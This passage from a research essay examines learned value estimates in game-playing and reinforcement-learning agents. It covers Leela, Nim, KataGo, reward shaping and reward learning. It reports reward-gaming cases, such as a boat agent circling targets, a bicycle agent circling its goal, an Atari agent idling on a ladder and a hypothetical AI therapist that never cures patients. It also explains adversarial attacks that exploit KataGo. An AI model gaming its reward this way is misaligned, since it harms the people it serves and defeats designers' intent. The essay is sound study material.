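| Before and after Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| The same position with the players' roles exchanged | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

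Leela produced these scores after searching 400 nodes. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* explains that Leela's search assigns exact scores to checkmates, stalemates and draws by rule, without using the network. The table therefore shows the inconsistency that remains after some search, and the value head alone may be less consistent. Searching eight times as many nodes reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Stockfish also had failures on every type of check, with either a neural network or its hand-written evaluation function, so inconsistency is not limited to learned estimates.

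The test with a single legal move best isolates estimation error. The player must make that move, so the position's value under any policy is the same before and after it. The two estimates might differ slightly because the second search starts one move further into the game, but players' mistakes cannot explain a large difference.

Mirror-image positions always have the same game value, but they have the same policy value only if the players treat them alike. If a network plays well on one board and badly on its reflection, its estimates for the two could differ and both be accurate. Comparing Leela's estimates before and after its recommended move is an even looser test, because the move may be a mistake. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move, but its estimate fell to 0% after that move.

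The results were much worse for rotated and reflected boards than for exchanged roles, likely in part because the rotated and reflected boards showed rarer positions. They had no pawns and four randomly placed pieces per side besides the kings, which seldom happens in real games, while the positions used for exchanging roles came from a database of played games. Fluri and colleagues also recorded the largest difference across seven rotations and reflections, which produces more failures than comparing one pair. Networks of this type usually receive the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so exchanging roles changes the input very little. The gap between 20.2% and 0.4% therefore does not measure the effect of rarity alone.

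Most of the differences were small, and which version of a board gets the higher score may be close to random. Averaging the estimates over all eight orientations would remove that part of the error. But the underlying failure is systematic, because pawns move in only one direction, so ordinary chess positions lack these symmetries and do little to train the network to respect them. Consistency checks also cannot detect a mistake that the network makes in the same way on every version of the board.

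### The nim-sum

In Nim, Shannon's example of a game with a short exact formula, whoever takes the last counter wins. The formula uses the *nim-sum*, which is found by writing the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and putting a 1 under each column with an odd number of ones and a 0 under each column with an even number. A player who faces a nonzero nim-sum can win by making it zero.

Here is the calculation for heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

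| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The player to move can win only by flipping the digits in the eights, twos and ones columns of a single heap. In the heap of 9, this changes 1001 to 0010, or 2, so the player should take seven counters. Every other heap has a 0 in the eights column, and flipping it would make the heap larger, so this is the only winning move.

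In *Impartial Games*, revised in January 2026, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap game started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and the larger games added heaps of 11 and then 13. On the position above, the policy network gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight counters, a losing move. The value network correctly rated the resulting position at −0.99. This is the reverse of the tic-tac-toe example, where the policy was right and the value wrong.

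The value network made mistakes as well. With heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, taking the whole heap of 10 wins, but the network gave a value of +0.62 to taking only nine of its counters, which loses. Tesauro's explanation of TD-Gammon's success depended on similar positions having similar errors, which cancel when the program compares moves. In Nim, a difference of one counter can turn a win into a loss, so a network that treats similar positions alike will often be wrong about one of them.

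### What the Nim accuracies measure

Zhou and Riis counted a value as correct if it was positive in a won position and negative in a lost one. The last column of the table shows how often a network would be correct if it always answered "win", based on a count of the positions with a nim-sum of zero.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy of the value network | Accuracy of always answering "win" |
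|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | near 50% | 93.6% |

In Nim, a position is lost for the player to move when its nim-sum is zero. With five heaps, exactly one size of the fifth heap makes the nim-sum zero for any sizes of the first four, so 2 × 4 × 6 × 8 = 384 of the 3,840 positions are lost. Calling every position won would therefore be right 90% of the time, so an accuracy of 90% is not evidence that the network learned the nim-sum. For six and seven heaps, Zhou and Riis tested 10,000 random positions. If these were representative, the networks did far worse than they would have by calling every position won.

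Training on game results could produce this failure even if the network fitted its target well. Suppose that five times in a game, whichever player is winning has to find the right move but misses it 20% of the time, and each miss gives the opponent the winning position. The player who starts with the winning position wins only if the number of misses is even, which has a probability of (1 + 0.6⁵)/2, or about 54%. The game value for that player is 1, but the policy value is only about 0.08. With weaker players, it would be even closer to zero.

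In the starting position with seven heaps, the policy network gave nearly equal probabilities to all legal moves, and the value network gave values near zero after each of them. Zero may be a good forecast when both players move almost at random. If so, some of the disagreement with the nim-sum arises because the values depend on how the agents play, and measuring how much would require the average results of games between the training agents. But the estimates are useless for improving play, and poor play keeps the training results uninformative.

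The agents' ratings nevertheless rose, and the seven-heap agent's rating kept improving for about 420 rounds of training. These ratings came from games against earlier versions of the same agent, so an agent could gain points by exploiting its predecessors' mistakes or by learning a few common positions.

An agent can win every game from the starting position without being able to judge most other positions. Zhou and Riis describe a board with one heap of two counters and many heaps of one. With 100 single counters, the first player takes both counters from the larger heap. The players then remove the single counters one at a time, and the first player is certain to take the last one and win. An agent only has to memorize its opening move to win, but to evaluate an arbitrary position it must know whether the number of remaining single counters is odd or even.

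### Why hiding one heap can hide the winner

Suppose a position has two visible heaps and one covered heap, each with between 0 and 3 counters, and that all four sizes of the covered heap are equally likely. If the visible heaps are 1 and 3, their nim-sum is 2, so the player to move loses only if the covered heap has 2 counters. If the visible heaps are 2 and 2, the player to move loses only if the covered heap is empty. The chance of a loss is one in four for these and all other pairs, so the visible heaps give no information about who wins.

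This exact result holds only if the covered heap can take every size needed to balance the others. In Zhou and Riis's five-heap game, if the player sees nine counters in the fifth heap, no size of the covered fourth heap can make the nim-sum zero, so the position must be a win. Hiding part of the board usually removes much less information in chess. If White is visibly a queen ahead, White is more likely to win, whatever is on the hidden squares.

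In chess and Go, partial knowledge helps an agent learn more. A chess network that has learned only the value of material predicts results better than chance, which improves its play and the training games that follow. AlphaZero roughly followed this pattern, learning about material first and king safety later. In Nim, knowledge of only some of the heaps may not improve predictions at all, so an agent may be unable to learn the complete rule gradually. Agents trained on wins and losses may likewise have to memorize positions in other games whose results depend on an exact combination of many parts.

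Zhou and Riis ran two controls to separate the difficulty of the rule from other problems with training. In the first, they replaced the networks with tables that store a separate policy and value for each position of five-heap Nim. The tables reached about 80% accuracy. This was about twice the network's accuracy at choosing moves, which suggests that the network had trouble representing the rule. The tables were no better than the network at estimating values, so this control does not show that the network caused the value errors.

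The second control gave each player separate heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the player with more counters has the advantage. The agent learned this within ten rounds of training. The result fits the parity explanation, but the new game is also much easier in other ways, since the same kind of move is always best.

Some chess positions have a structure similar to Nim's, especially endgames in which a player would prefer not to move. Zhou and Riis tested Leela on a position built to behave like a small game of Nim. The policy head gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%. But the value head correctly rated the position after the winning move higher, at +0.81, compared with −0.63 after the losing move. This single example is evidence of a parity problem in Leela's choice of moves, but not in its value estimates.

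## Whether search corrects a wrong estimate

AlphaZero's search uses the real result wherever it reaches the end of a game, and the network's estimate everywhere else. In 2024 this design led to a disagreement about whether such a program optimizes the result itself or only something its network has learned to associate with winning. The disagreement began in the comments under an essay by Alex Turner, whose doctorate was in reinforcement learning theory.

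*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) mainly criticizes arguments that AI systems will come to scheme against people. Turner also claims that reward is a tool for controlling how strongly each training example changes a network, and that nobody has used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally seeks reward. A commenter objected that AlphaZero does optimize its reward, because it searches.

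### The two arguments

The commenter's case has three premises:

1. With enough simulations, Monte Carlo tree search converges on the complete game tree with real results at its ends, so errors in the network's estimates wash out.
2. The network learns its estimates from those results, and further training corrects them.
3. The network is therefore only a cache, a store of earlier answers that saves computing them again. Adding a cache to a function does not change what the function computes.

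If these hold, AlphaZero as a whole optimizes the result and will give up pieces whenever its search finds that this helps it win.

Turner's reply also has three premises:

1. A system optimizes reward if most of its optimization comes from an explicit search for reward.
2. Most of AlphaZero's optimization comes from its learned evaluator, since the network plays extremely well without search.
3. The evaluator may have learned to track something that merely went along with reward in training, such as capturing pieces.

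He would accept the commenter's conclusion for a program whose search worked directly on rewards. Another commenter took a middle position, describing programs like AlphaGo as searching directly for reward with guidance from learned heuristics.

The disagreement is partly about what "reward optimizer" means. In an earlier essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner defined it as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. That definition is hard to apply to chess or Go, where winning is both the task and the reward. Experiments can still test whether search overrides a wrong estimate in a realistic amount of time.

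### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 2006 that with UCT, a standard form of Monte Carlo tree search, the probability of choosing an inferior move approaches zero as the number of simulations grows. The theorem holds however bad the early estimates are, but it describes what happens as search continues indefinitely.

AlphaZero chooses which move to explore by a different rule, and correction under this rule can be slow. Its exploration bonus U grows with the square root of the position's total visits, so every move with a nonzero prior probability P eventually gets more visits.

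Suppose the best move has P = 0.01, its estimated value is 0.5 below that of an inferior move, and the exploration constant is 1.5. The best move's bonus is then 0.015 × √(total visits) / (1 + its own visits). The search returns to that move only when the bonus is above about 0.5, so the move gets at most roughly 0.03 × √(total visits) visits. That means no visits in a search of 800 simulations, about 30 in a million and about 950 in a billion. The search must find out why the move is good within those few visits. In 2007 Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos constructed much worse cases for UCT, in which the time needed grows as a tower of exponentials whose height increases with the depth of the tree.

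Searching every line is impractical. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, so looking ten moves ahead means examining 250¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, lines. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training, and even a billion would not cover every line four moves deep. A minimax search can skip lines that cannot affect the result, but even in the best case, when it already examines the best moves first, about 2 × 10¹² lines remain.

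Programs look far ahead by ignoring most moves, and the network largely determines which ones they ignore. The network differs from a cache of correctly computed answers because it also produces answers for positions that no search has examined. The KataGo network discussed below learned from about 57 million games, while Go has roughly 10¹⁷² positions.

Training corrects estimates, as the commenter argued, but mainly for positions like those in the training games. The tic-tac-toe agent that played perfectly but misjudged rare positions is a small example. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) study the gap between strong and perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp, where they can check an agent against exact answers.

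Turner's claim that the network accounts for most of the playing strength is harder to test. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimated the strength of KataGo's best network at the time. Without search, it rated about 2,740 Elo, the level of a weak professional. With 512 visits (roughly, simulations) per move, it rated about 4,500, when the best human rated 3,845. At these ratings, the network without search would win about one game in 25,000 against the same network with search.

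The network alone is very strong, but search adds a great deal. There is no agreed way to convert these ratings into shares of "optimization". Much of what search adds comes from comparing the network's own estimates of positions several moves ahead, so even a large gain from search does not mean that the program is working directly from game results.

### How deeper search can make a choice worse

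Extra search can make decisions worse when it is still far from exhaustive, an effect researchers call game-tree pathology. Dana Nau showed this around 1980, and Judea Pearl analysed it a few years later.

Suppose every position has two legal moves, the player to move wins 62% of positions at every depth, and wins and losses are scattered independently. An evaluation function names the wrong winner 10% of the time. A program that looks one move ahead calls a position lost only if both moves seem to lead to a win for the opponent. In a position that really is lost, both evaluations must be right, which has a probability of 0.9² = 0.81. The program is therefore wrong about 19% of lost positions. It is wrong about only 7% of won ones, but its overall error still rises from 10% to about 12%. Repeating the calculation gives these figures:

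| Moves searched ahead | Positions given the wrong winner |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 6 | 25% |

The errors grow because taking maximums and minimums treats each estimate as exact. A single wrong estimate can change the score of the position above it, and deeper searches include more estimates.

In most real games, deeper search improves play. Nau found that deeper search can stop making play worse when neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. In the extreme case, every continuation of a position has the same winner. With the same evaluation function, a program that looks two moves ahead is then wrong about only 3.6% of won positions and 2% of lost ones, because correct estimates override the occasional wrong one. Pearl pointed to positions where the game ends early, which a search can score exactly. Evaluation functions also tend to become more accurate near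 the end of the game.

The improvement from 10% to 2% or 3.6% requires the errors to be independent. As with averaging, it disappears when the network misjudges many related positions for the same reason. The search then has to reach the actual loss to correct the estimate.

### An error that a little search repairs

Wang and colleagues looked for such families of positions by training an adversary to beat KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. It started with random weights and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, which did not change during the training.

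AlphaZero's search assumes that the opponent plays as AlphaZero's own network would. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's moves, so it could plan to exploit mistakes that a good player would not make. The researchers started the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo so that it had a chance to win, and moved it to a stronger version each time it won often enough.

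When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won 99.9% of its games by inducing KataGo to pass too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass consecutively. Under the computer rules used in these games, an empty area bordered by stones of both colours counts for neither player. The adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones across the rest of the board. KataGo passed as if those stones were already dead, then the adversary passed, and KataGo had the lower score.

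In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its value head always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points one move before losing by 86.

A small amount of search removed this weakness. Even when the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly, it won only 8% of games against KataGo with 16 visits per move, and it could not exploit KataGo with 32 or more. The game ends if both players pass, so a short search reaches the real result and uses it in place of the network's estimate.

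### An error that search does not repair

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and trained a second adversary. By the end of its training, this adversary was playing against KataGo with 131,072 visits of search per move. The training used about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo's network, but fewer than 2% as many games.

This adversary wins by capturing a large group of stones. In Go, a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary first places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. Over 100 or more moves, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually has simple ways to save the ring, and Wang and colleagues judged that even someone who had played for a few months might find them.

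| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo had the restriction on passing in the first two rows. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits without the restriction, so it was not exploiting the restriction.

With only 50 games each, the difference between 82% and 72% could be due to chance. A search of ten million visits takes over an hour per move on expensive consumer hardware. KataGo ran it in 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken play for a given number of visits. The overall result is still clear, because KataGo is already stronger than the best humans at about 128 visits.

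The adversary plays badly. It ranked as a beginner in more than 2,300 public games and lost to a novice on the research team, so its wins come from a specific weakness in KataGo. Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both at settings where people almost never beat them. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records, beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program on a public server.

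In a typical loss, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often just one move before its ring of stones is captured. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the estimate had passed 90% before move 10. KataGo could still have saved its ring until move 189, when the adversary closed off the last escape.

### Why more visits help only sometimes

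Win rates alone do not show whether search helps KataGo judge these positions, because a version that searches more might form fewer rings or behave less like the opponent the adversary was trained to exploit. The researchers therefore found KataGo's last chance to win in each of ten games it lost, and gave it more visits in that position.

| Visits | Positions in which KataGo chose a winning move |
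|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

So search corrects many of these errors. However, the positions came from an earlier adversary that had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. After training against deeper search, the adversary set longer traps. In samples of 25 games, the average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture and the capture itself rose from 6.4 to 8.4.

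Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while searching a million visits per move, and gave it a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is about a hundred times as many as programs typically use in tournaments against each other. The sample is small and drawn only from losses, but the adversary wins most games at a million visits, so such positions are not rare when the two play.

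A rough calculation shows how a few extra moves can make a search much less likely to find a capture. Suppose the adversary needs four particular moves, and the search gives each one 2% of its visits from the position where that move becomes available. Only 0.02⁴ of the simulations, or about one in six million, will follow the whole line. If a capture needs only two such moves, the proportion is one in 2,500. The actual percentages depend on the position, but the search takes longer to find the capture when the network gives the adversary's moves low ratings.

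These results support Turner's view of how such programs work with realistic amounts of search. The convergence theorem is true, and KataGo would save its stones if its search were unlimited. With the amount of search people can run, it still loses them, because the network both misestimates the position and directs the search away from the moves that would show the error.

### Training on the positions that search misses

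KataGo's developers tried to correct the estimate itself. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its training games with the attack already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo using just 32 visits per move.

The researchers then trained the adversary further against the new networks. It won 47% of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games with 100,000 visits, still by capturing rings of stones. The defence did help, since the attack had previously won over 95% of games at 4,096 visits, and the further training took roughly half as much computing power as the original training. But KataGo had learned to counter particular versions of the attack better than the attack in general.

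Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three broader defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's own method of training on prepared positions. The second alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo against them. The third replaced the usual type of network with a vision transformer. Newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variants of the same attack. The vision transformer's failure suggests that the weakness does not come only from the design of KataGo's network. The networks were trained by 2024, so the results do not establish how often a current Go program would lose.

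The defences partly support the commenter's claim that training eventually corrects the network. Training does correct it when the games contain the relevant positions. Ordinary self-play had produced few of them because neither side knew how to exploit a ring, so the researchers had to supply an opponent that did.

### A mistake or a wrong goal

KataGo's failure would be goal divergence if the program favored some feature of these positions, such as large connected groups, for its own sake, even when that meant losing. Such a program should keep favoring that feature after its search has found the capture. KataGo instead changed its move in most of the positions where it received enough visits, and its estimated chance of winning fell sharply once the capture was close. Its value head was still predicting the result of the game, but inaccurately.

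Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, only one of which contained a complete ring. The activity was similar in both until layer 26, where a few channels responded very differently. Training against the attack mostly changed the same channels. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the network had trouble judging the condition of ring-shaped groups.

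Some of the error may be policy dependence rather than estimation error. KataGo's network learned to predict games between copies of KataGo. If both copies overlook the same capture, the side with the ring may really win 99% of those games. The estimate would then be accurate for KataGo's own play but wrong against an opponent who knows the attack. Playing these positions out with KataGo on both sides would show how much of the error comes from each source.

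Turner is right that a reward for winning does not guarantee a network that estimates the chances of winning accurately in every position, and search cannot be relied on to correct its errors. But a wrong estimate that survives search is not by itself evidence of a different goal, because where search cannot reach the loss, a program that misjudges the position may choose the same move as one with a goal other than winning.

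## What happens when an intermediate estimate is used as a goal

KataGo's network overrated its rings of stones, but training rewarded KataGo mainly for winning and never for a high rating. An estimate becomes a goal when an agent chooses plans for their high ratings, or when a designer makes the estimate part of the reward.

### The dispute over value and reward

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of possible AI systems that learn somewhat like the brain, has warned about agents that plan with a learned value function. He first wrote that the value function might differ from the reward function, and later that it was bound to, because the two take different inputs. In these agents, the value function scores ideas in the agent's model of the world, including abstract ones such as differentiating both sides of an equation.

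Another researcher objected that nobody should want to remove this difference in kind. A value function is correct if it solves the planning problem defined by the reward, that is, if it satisfies the Bellman equation for that reward. Suppose an agent on a playground slide earns reward for being high up. Near the top its reward is large, but the value of its position is low because it will soon be at the bottom. Byrnes conceded the point and agreed to compare the value function with the expected sum of rewards instead.

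That leaves estimation error, which could be more serious than usual in this kind of agent. The agent considers possible plans and carries out those its value function rates highly. Reward corrects the value function only afterwards, and Byrnes compared reward to an outsider who occasionally edits the agent's goals. Until a correction comes, the agent will pursue a plan that it wrongly rates highly.

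The critic therefore suggested that a good value function must never be catastrophically wrong, however accurate it is on average. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 plans that are all worth 0, and rates 999 of them correctly and one at +5. Its average error is only 0.005, but it will choose the plan it misjudged. If that plan does irreversible harm, correcting the estimate afterward won't undo it. Byrnes's claim therefore holds in a narrower form: a wrong estimate is still an estimation error, but it can work like a goal for as long as the agent plans by it.

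### Rewarding progress without changing the best policy

Designers sometimes deliberately add an estimate of progress to the reward so that an agent learns faster when the true reward comes late, a practice known as reward shaping. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes two cases in which this went wrong. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal without finishing the task. In a boat-racing game that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described in 2016, an agent rewarded for hitting targets along the course drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of completing the lap.

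In both cases, the agent could earn the same reward repeatedly. If each metre closer to the goal earns 1 and each metre farther away earns 0, riding from 10 metres to 8 and back earns 2 every time. Subtracting 1 for each metre farther away would reduce the loop's total to zero. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the basic requirement when there is no discounting is that the added rewards around any loop sum to zero.

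Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gave a general way to meet this requirement. The designer chooses any function Φ that scores states, called a potential, and adds the following reward for each step from state s to state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Over T steps, the added rewards, with their discounts, are:

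[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer gives finished games a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left. In a task that never ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Since −Φ(s₀) depends only on the starting state, the added rewards change every policy's total by the same amount and leave the best policy unchanged.

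Giving the agent Φ itself as a reward on every move does not have this property. Suppose a chess agent's potential is 0.05 for each point of material it is ahead, so an extra queen is worth 0.45. Suppose also that γ is 1, material is level until the agent wins a queen, and neither side captures anything afterwards.

| What the agent does after winning the queen | Result alone | Result plus F | Result plus Φ after every move |
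|---|---|---|---|
| Mates on the next move | 1 | 1 | 1.45 |
| Waits 20 moves, then mates | 1 | 1 | 10.45 |
| Waits 20 moves, then draws | 0 | 0 | 9.45 |

If the agent is rewarded for changes in the estimate (F), it gains 0.45 for winning the queen and loses that 0.45 when the game ends. If it instead receives the estimate itself (Φ) as a reward on every move, a slow draw earns much more total reward than a quick win.

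Ng and colleagues also proved that F is the only kind of addition that is safe in every environment. With any other addition, a worse policy might earn the most reward, and the designer would need to know more about the task to rule this out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a particular task.

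A potential that estimates value poorly doesn't change which policy is best, but a good estimate makes learning easier. If Φ is the exact value under the best policy, the reward plus F averages zero for the best moves and less than zero for all others, so the agent can find the best move without looking further ahead. Ng and colleagues report that potentials based on distance or subgoals substantially reduced learning time.

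Eric Wiewiora later showed that adding F has the same effect as changing the agent's initial value estimates, according to *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010). The designer's estimate is therefore a first guess that the agent corrects as it learns. However, the guarantee applies to agents that maximize their total reward. An agent that maximizes only its next reward would still try to increase Φ at every step, whether or not this led to a win.

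### Paying for the value of a state

As Van Roy (2025) explains in *Reward Learning*, a chess player protects the queen only as a means of winning, so it is easy to keep the potential separate from the objective. In most other tasks, it is harder to write down what people want for its own sake. Marklund and colleagues studied what happens when a reward function also gives reward for things that people value only as a means.

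Let r be the true reward and V∗ the value of a state, which here means how much the future rewards from that state exceed the best long-run average in total. A proxy reward r̂ *conflates* reward with value if there are numbers c > 0, k and β such that:

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V∗, with β greater than 0 and at most 1

The number β measures the degree of conflation. When β = 1, the agent receives the value of every state it visits as reward. The constants c and k are included because rescaling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, does not change which policy is best.

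Marklund and colleagues show the danger with a three-state environment in which the agent chooses "move" or "stay" at each step. The table gives one version.

| State | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step | Where the agent can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | "Move" has a 1% chance of reaching the instrumental state |
| Instrumental | −1 | 1 | "Move" leads to the goal; "stay" keeps the agent here |
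| Goal | 20 | 20 | Back to the common state |

The designer wants the agent to choose "move" every time. An agent that does so spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one at the goal. Its average true reward is (−1 + 20)/102, or about 0.19 per step, and its average proxy reward is (1 + 20)/102, or about 0.21. An agent that stays in the instrumental state gets a proxy reward of 1 on every step, so an agent that maximizes the proxy will stay there and get a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

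The proxy in the table fits the definition with β of only about 0.10. Even a proxy reward of 0.2 for the instrumental state would make staying there the best policy. More generally, if the reward for reaching the goal is M and the agent has probability ε of leaving the common state at each step, staying in the instrumental state is the best policy once β exceeds roughly 1/M + ε. This threshold is about 0.06 in the example, and about 0.002 if M is 1,000 and ε is 0.001.

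Marklund and colleagues prove a general result for this environment in their Theorem 1. For any fixed minimum degree of conflation β, however small, every policy that maximizes the proxy averages −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Their proof uses M > 9/β² and ε < β/3, so β = 0.1 would require a goal worth more than 900. These bounds simplify the proof but are much stricter than necessary, as the example with M = 20 shows.

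The same value estimate would be harmless if used as a potential. Staying in the instrumental state would then add V∗ − V∗ = 0 on each step, so the agent would still average −1 there and would do better to continue to the goal. The harm comes from rewarding the agent for being in a valuable state, when it should gain credit only for reaching that state and lose the credit on leaving.

The theorem covers only this artificial environment, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition to be too strict for most real reward functions. They suggest that conflation is most dangerous in environments that have both high-reward states the agent cannot visit often and high-value states that it can visit often but that give much less reward than average. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that receives reward when a patient resists a compulsion for a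 short time. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the therapist could get the most reward by repeating short exercises and never moving on to the longer ones needed for a cure.

### The agent on the ladder

An intermediate estimate can become a goal even if nobody decides to reward intermediate steps. One common way to learn a reward function is to have people watch two short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the one they prefer. Training then fits a reward function to their choices, on the assumption that people compare only the rewards earned within the clips. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. If neither clip reaches a treasure but one ends closer to it, most people will prefer that clip, and the fitted function will reward the agent for being close.

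Marklund and colleagues prove that this can produce complete conflation. They assume unlimited data, single-step clips, enough comparisons to connect all the states, and people who judge a clip by its reward plus the value of the state where it ends. Under these conditions, the learned reward equals V∗ plus a constant, so β is 1. In the three-state environment with ε = 0.01, an agent trained on that reward would stay in the instrumental state whenever the goal was worth more than about 1.01. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues did not test the model of how people choose that the theorem depends on.

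An agent that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained on Atari games in 2018 illustrates the problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. In Private Eye, it moved back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him. In both games, the agent learned from a reward function fitted to human judgments. One would expect this behaviour if that function rewarded the agent for being close to success.

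Other faults in a learned reward could look similar. The Private Eye agent sometimes jumped and missed, and Marklund and colleagues think the learned reward also gave credit for nearly catching the suspect. They treat this as a separate problem. The two games therefore illustrate the theory but do not show how often learned rewards fail in this way.

The ladder agent is also weak evidence about the estimates that agents form for themselves. People's estimates of progress had become part of its learned reward, and its own value function may have predicted that reward well. It therefore differs from an agent that acquires an intermediate goal while training on a correct reward.

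One possible remedy, proposed by Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy in 2024, is to fit a reward function and a value function together to people's choices, using a model in which people take both into account. Marklund and colleagues warn, however, that separating reward from value perfectly may be too difficult, and that in their example even slight conflation causes failure.

### Limited agents that do better with a different reward

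Singh and colleagues found cases in which an agent scores much higher on the designer's objective when the designer's reward is replaced with a different one. In the earlier examples, adding an intermediate reward at best left the agent's final behaviour unchanged.

The optimal reward framework separates the objective, called fitness, from the reward that the agent learns from. The *optimal reward* for an agent is the one that gives the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it in the environments of interest. The true objective is itself one of the candidate rewards, so learning from the optimal reward gives at least as high an expected fitness as learning from the true objective.

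In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms on a 3 × 3 grid divided into three corridors. There is one worm at a time, at the end of a corridor, and the bird can see it only from there. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The objective is the number of worms eaten. The bird builds a model of the grid from experience and plans with it, but the model cannot represent which corridors the bird has checked since its last meal.

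Singh and colleagues looked for the best reward of the form:

reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/n)

Here n is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state, so the second term rewards the bird for doing something it has not done recently. The best weights found were a = 0.147 and b = 0.989. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested the same reward in longer runs and added a planner that tracks where the worm could be. The table gives averages over 200 trials.

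| Agent | Worms in a life of 10,000 steps | Worms per 10,000 steps in runs of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| Random actions | 60.5 | 60 |
| Reward for eating and for actions not taken recently | 408.7 | 745 |
| Planner that tracks where the worm could be | – | 1,153 |

The agent with the correct reward did far worse than random behaviour. Its model predicted food where it had found food before, so it got stuck and stopped exploring. The novelty reward made the agent search the corridors systematically, even though its model was still wrong. With that reward, the agent ate about 375 times as many worms in the shorter runs, even though the reward weighted novelty much more heavily than eating.

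Potential-based shaping could not have fixed this, because it preserves the best policy, and the best policy according to the bird's model kept it from finding food. Singh and colleagues also point out that the effect of shaping fades as the agent learns, whereas this bird needed to keep exploring throughout its life.

In one version, the bird can see the worm but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, and Sorg and colleagues varied that number. A bird that doesn't plan at all acts at random whatever its reward. It never needs to plan more than eight steps ahead, and if it can plan that far, the reward for eating already produces the best behaviour. A different reward helped when the bird could plan some steps but fewer than eight, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that agents without any limits would gain nothing from a reward other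 than the designer's.

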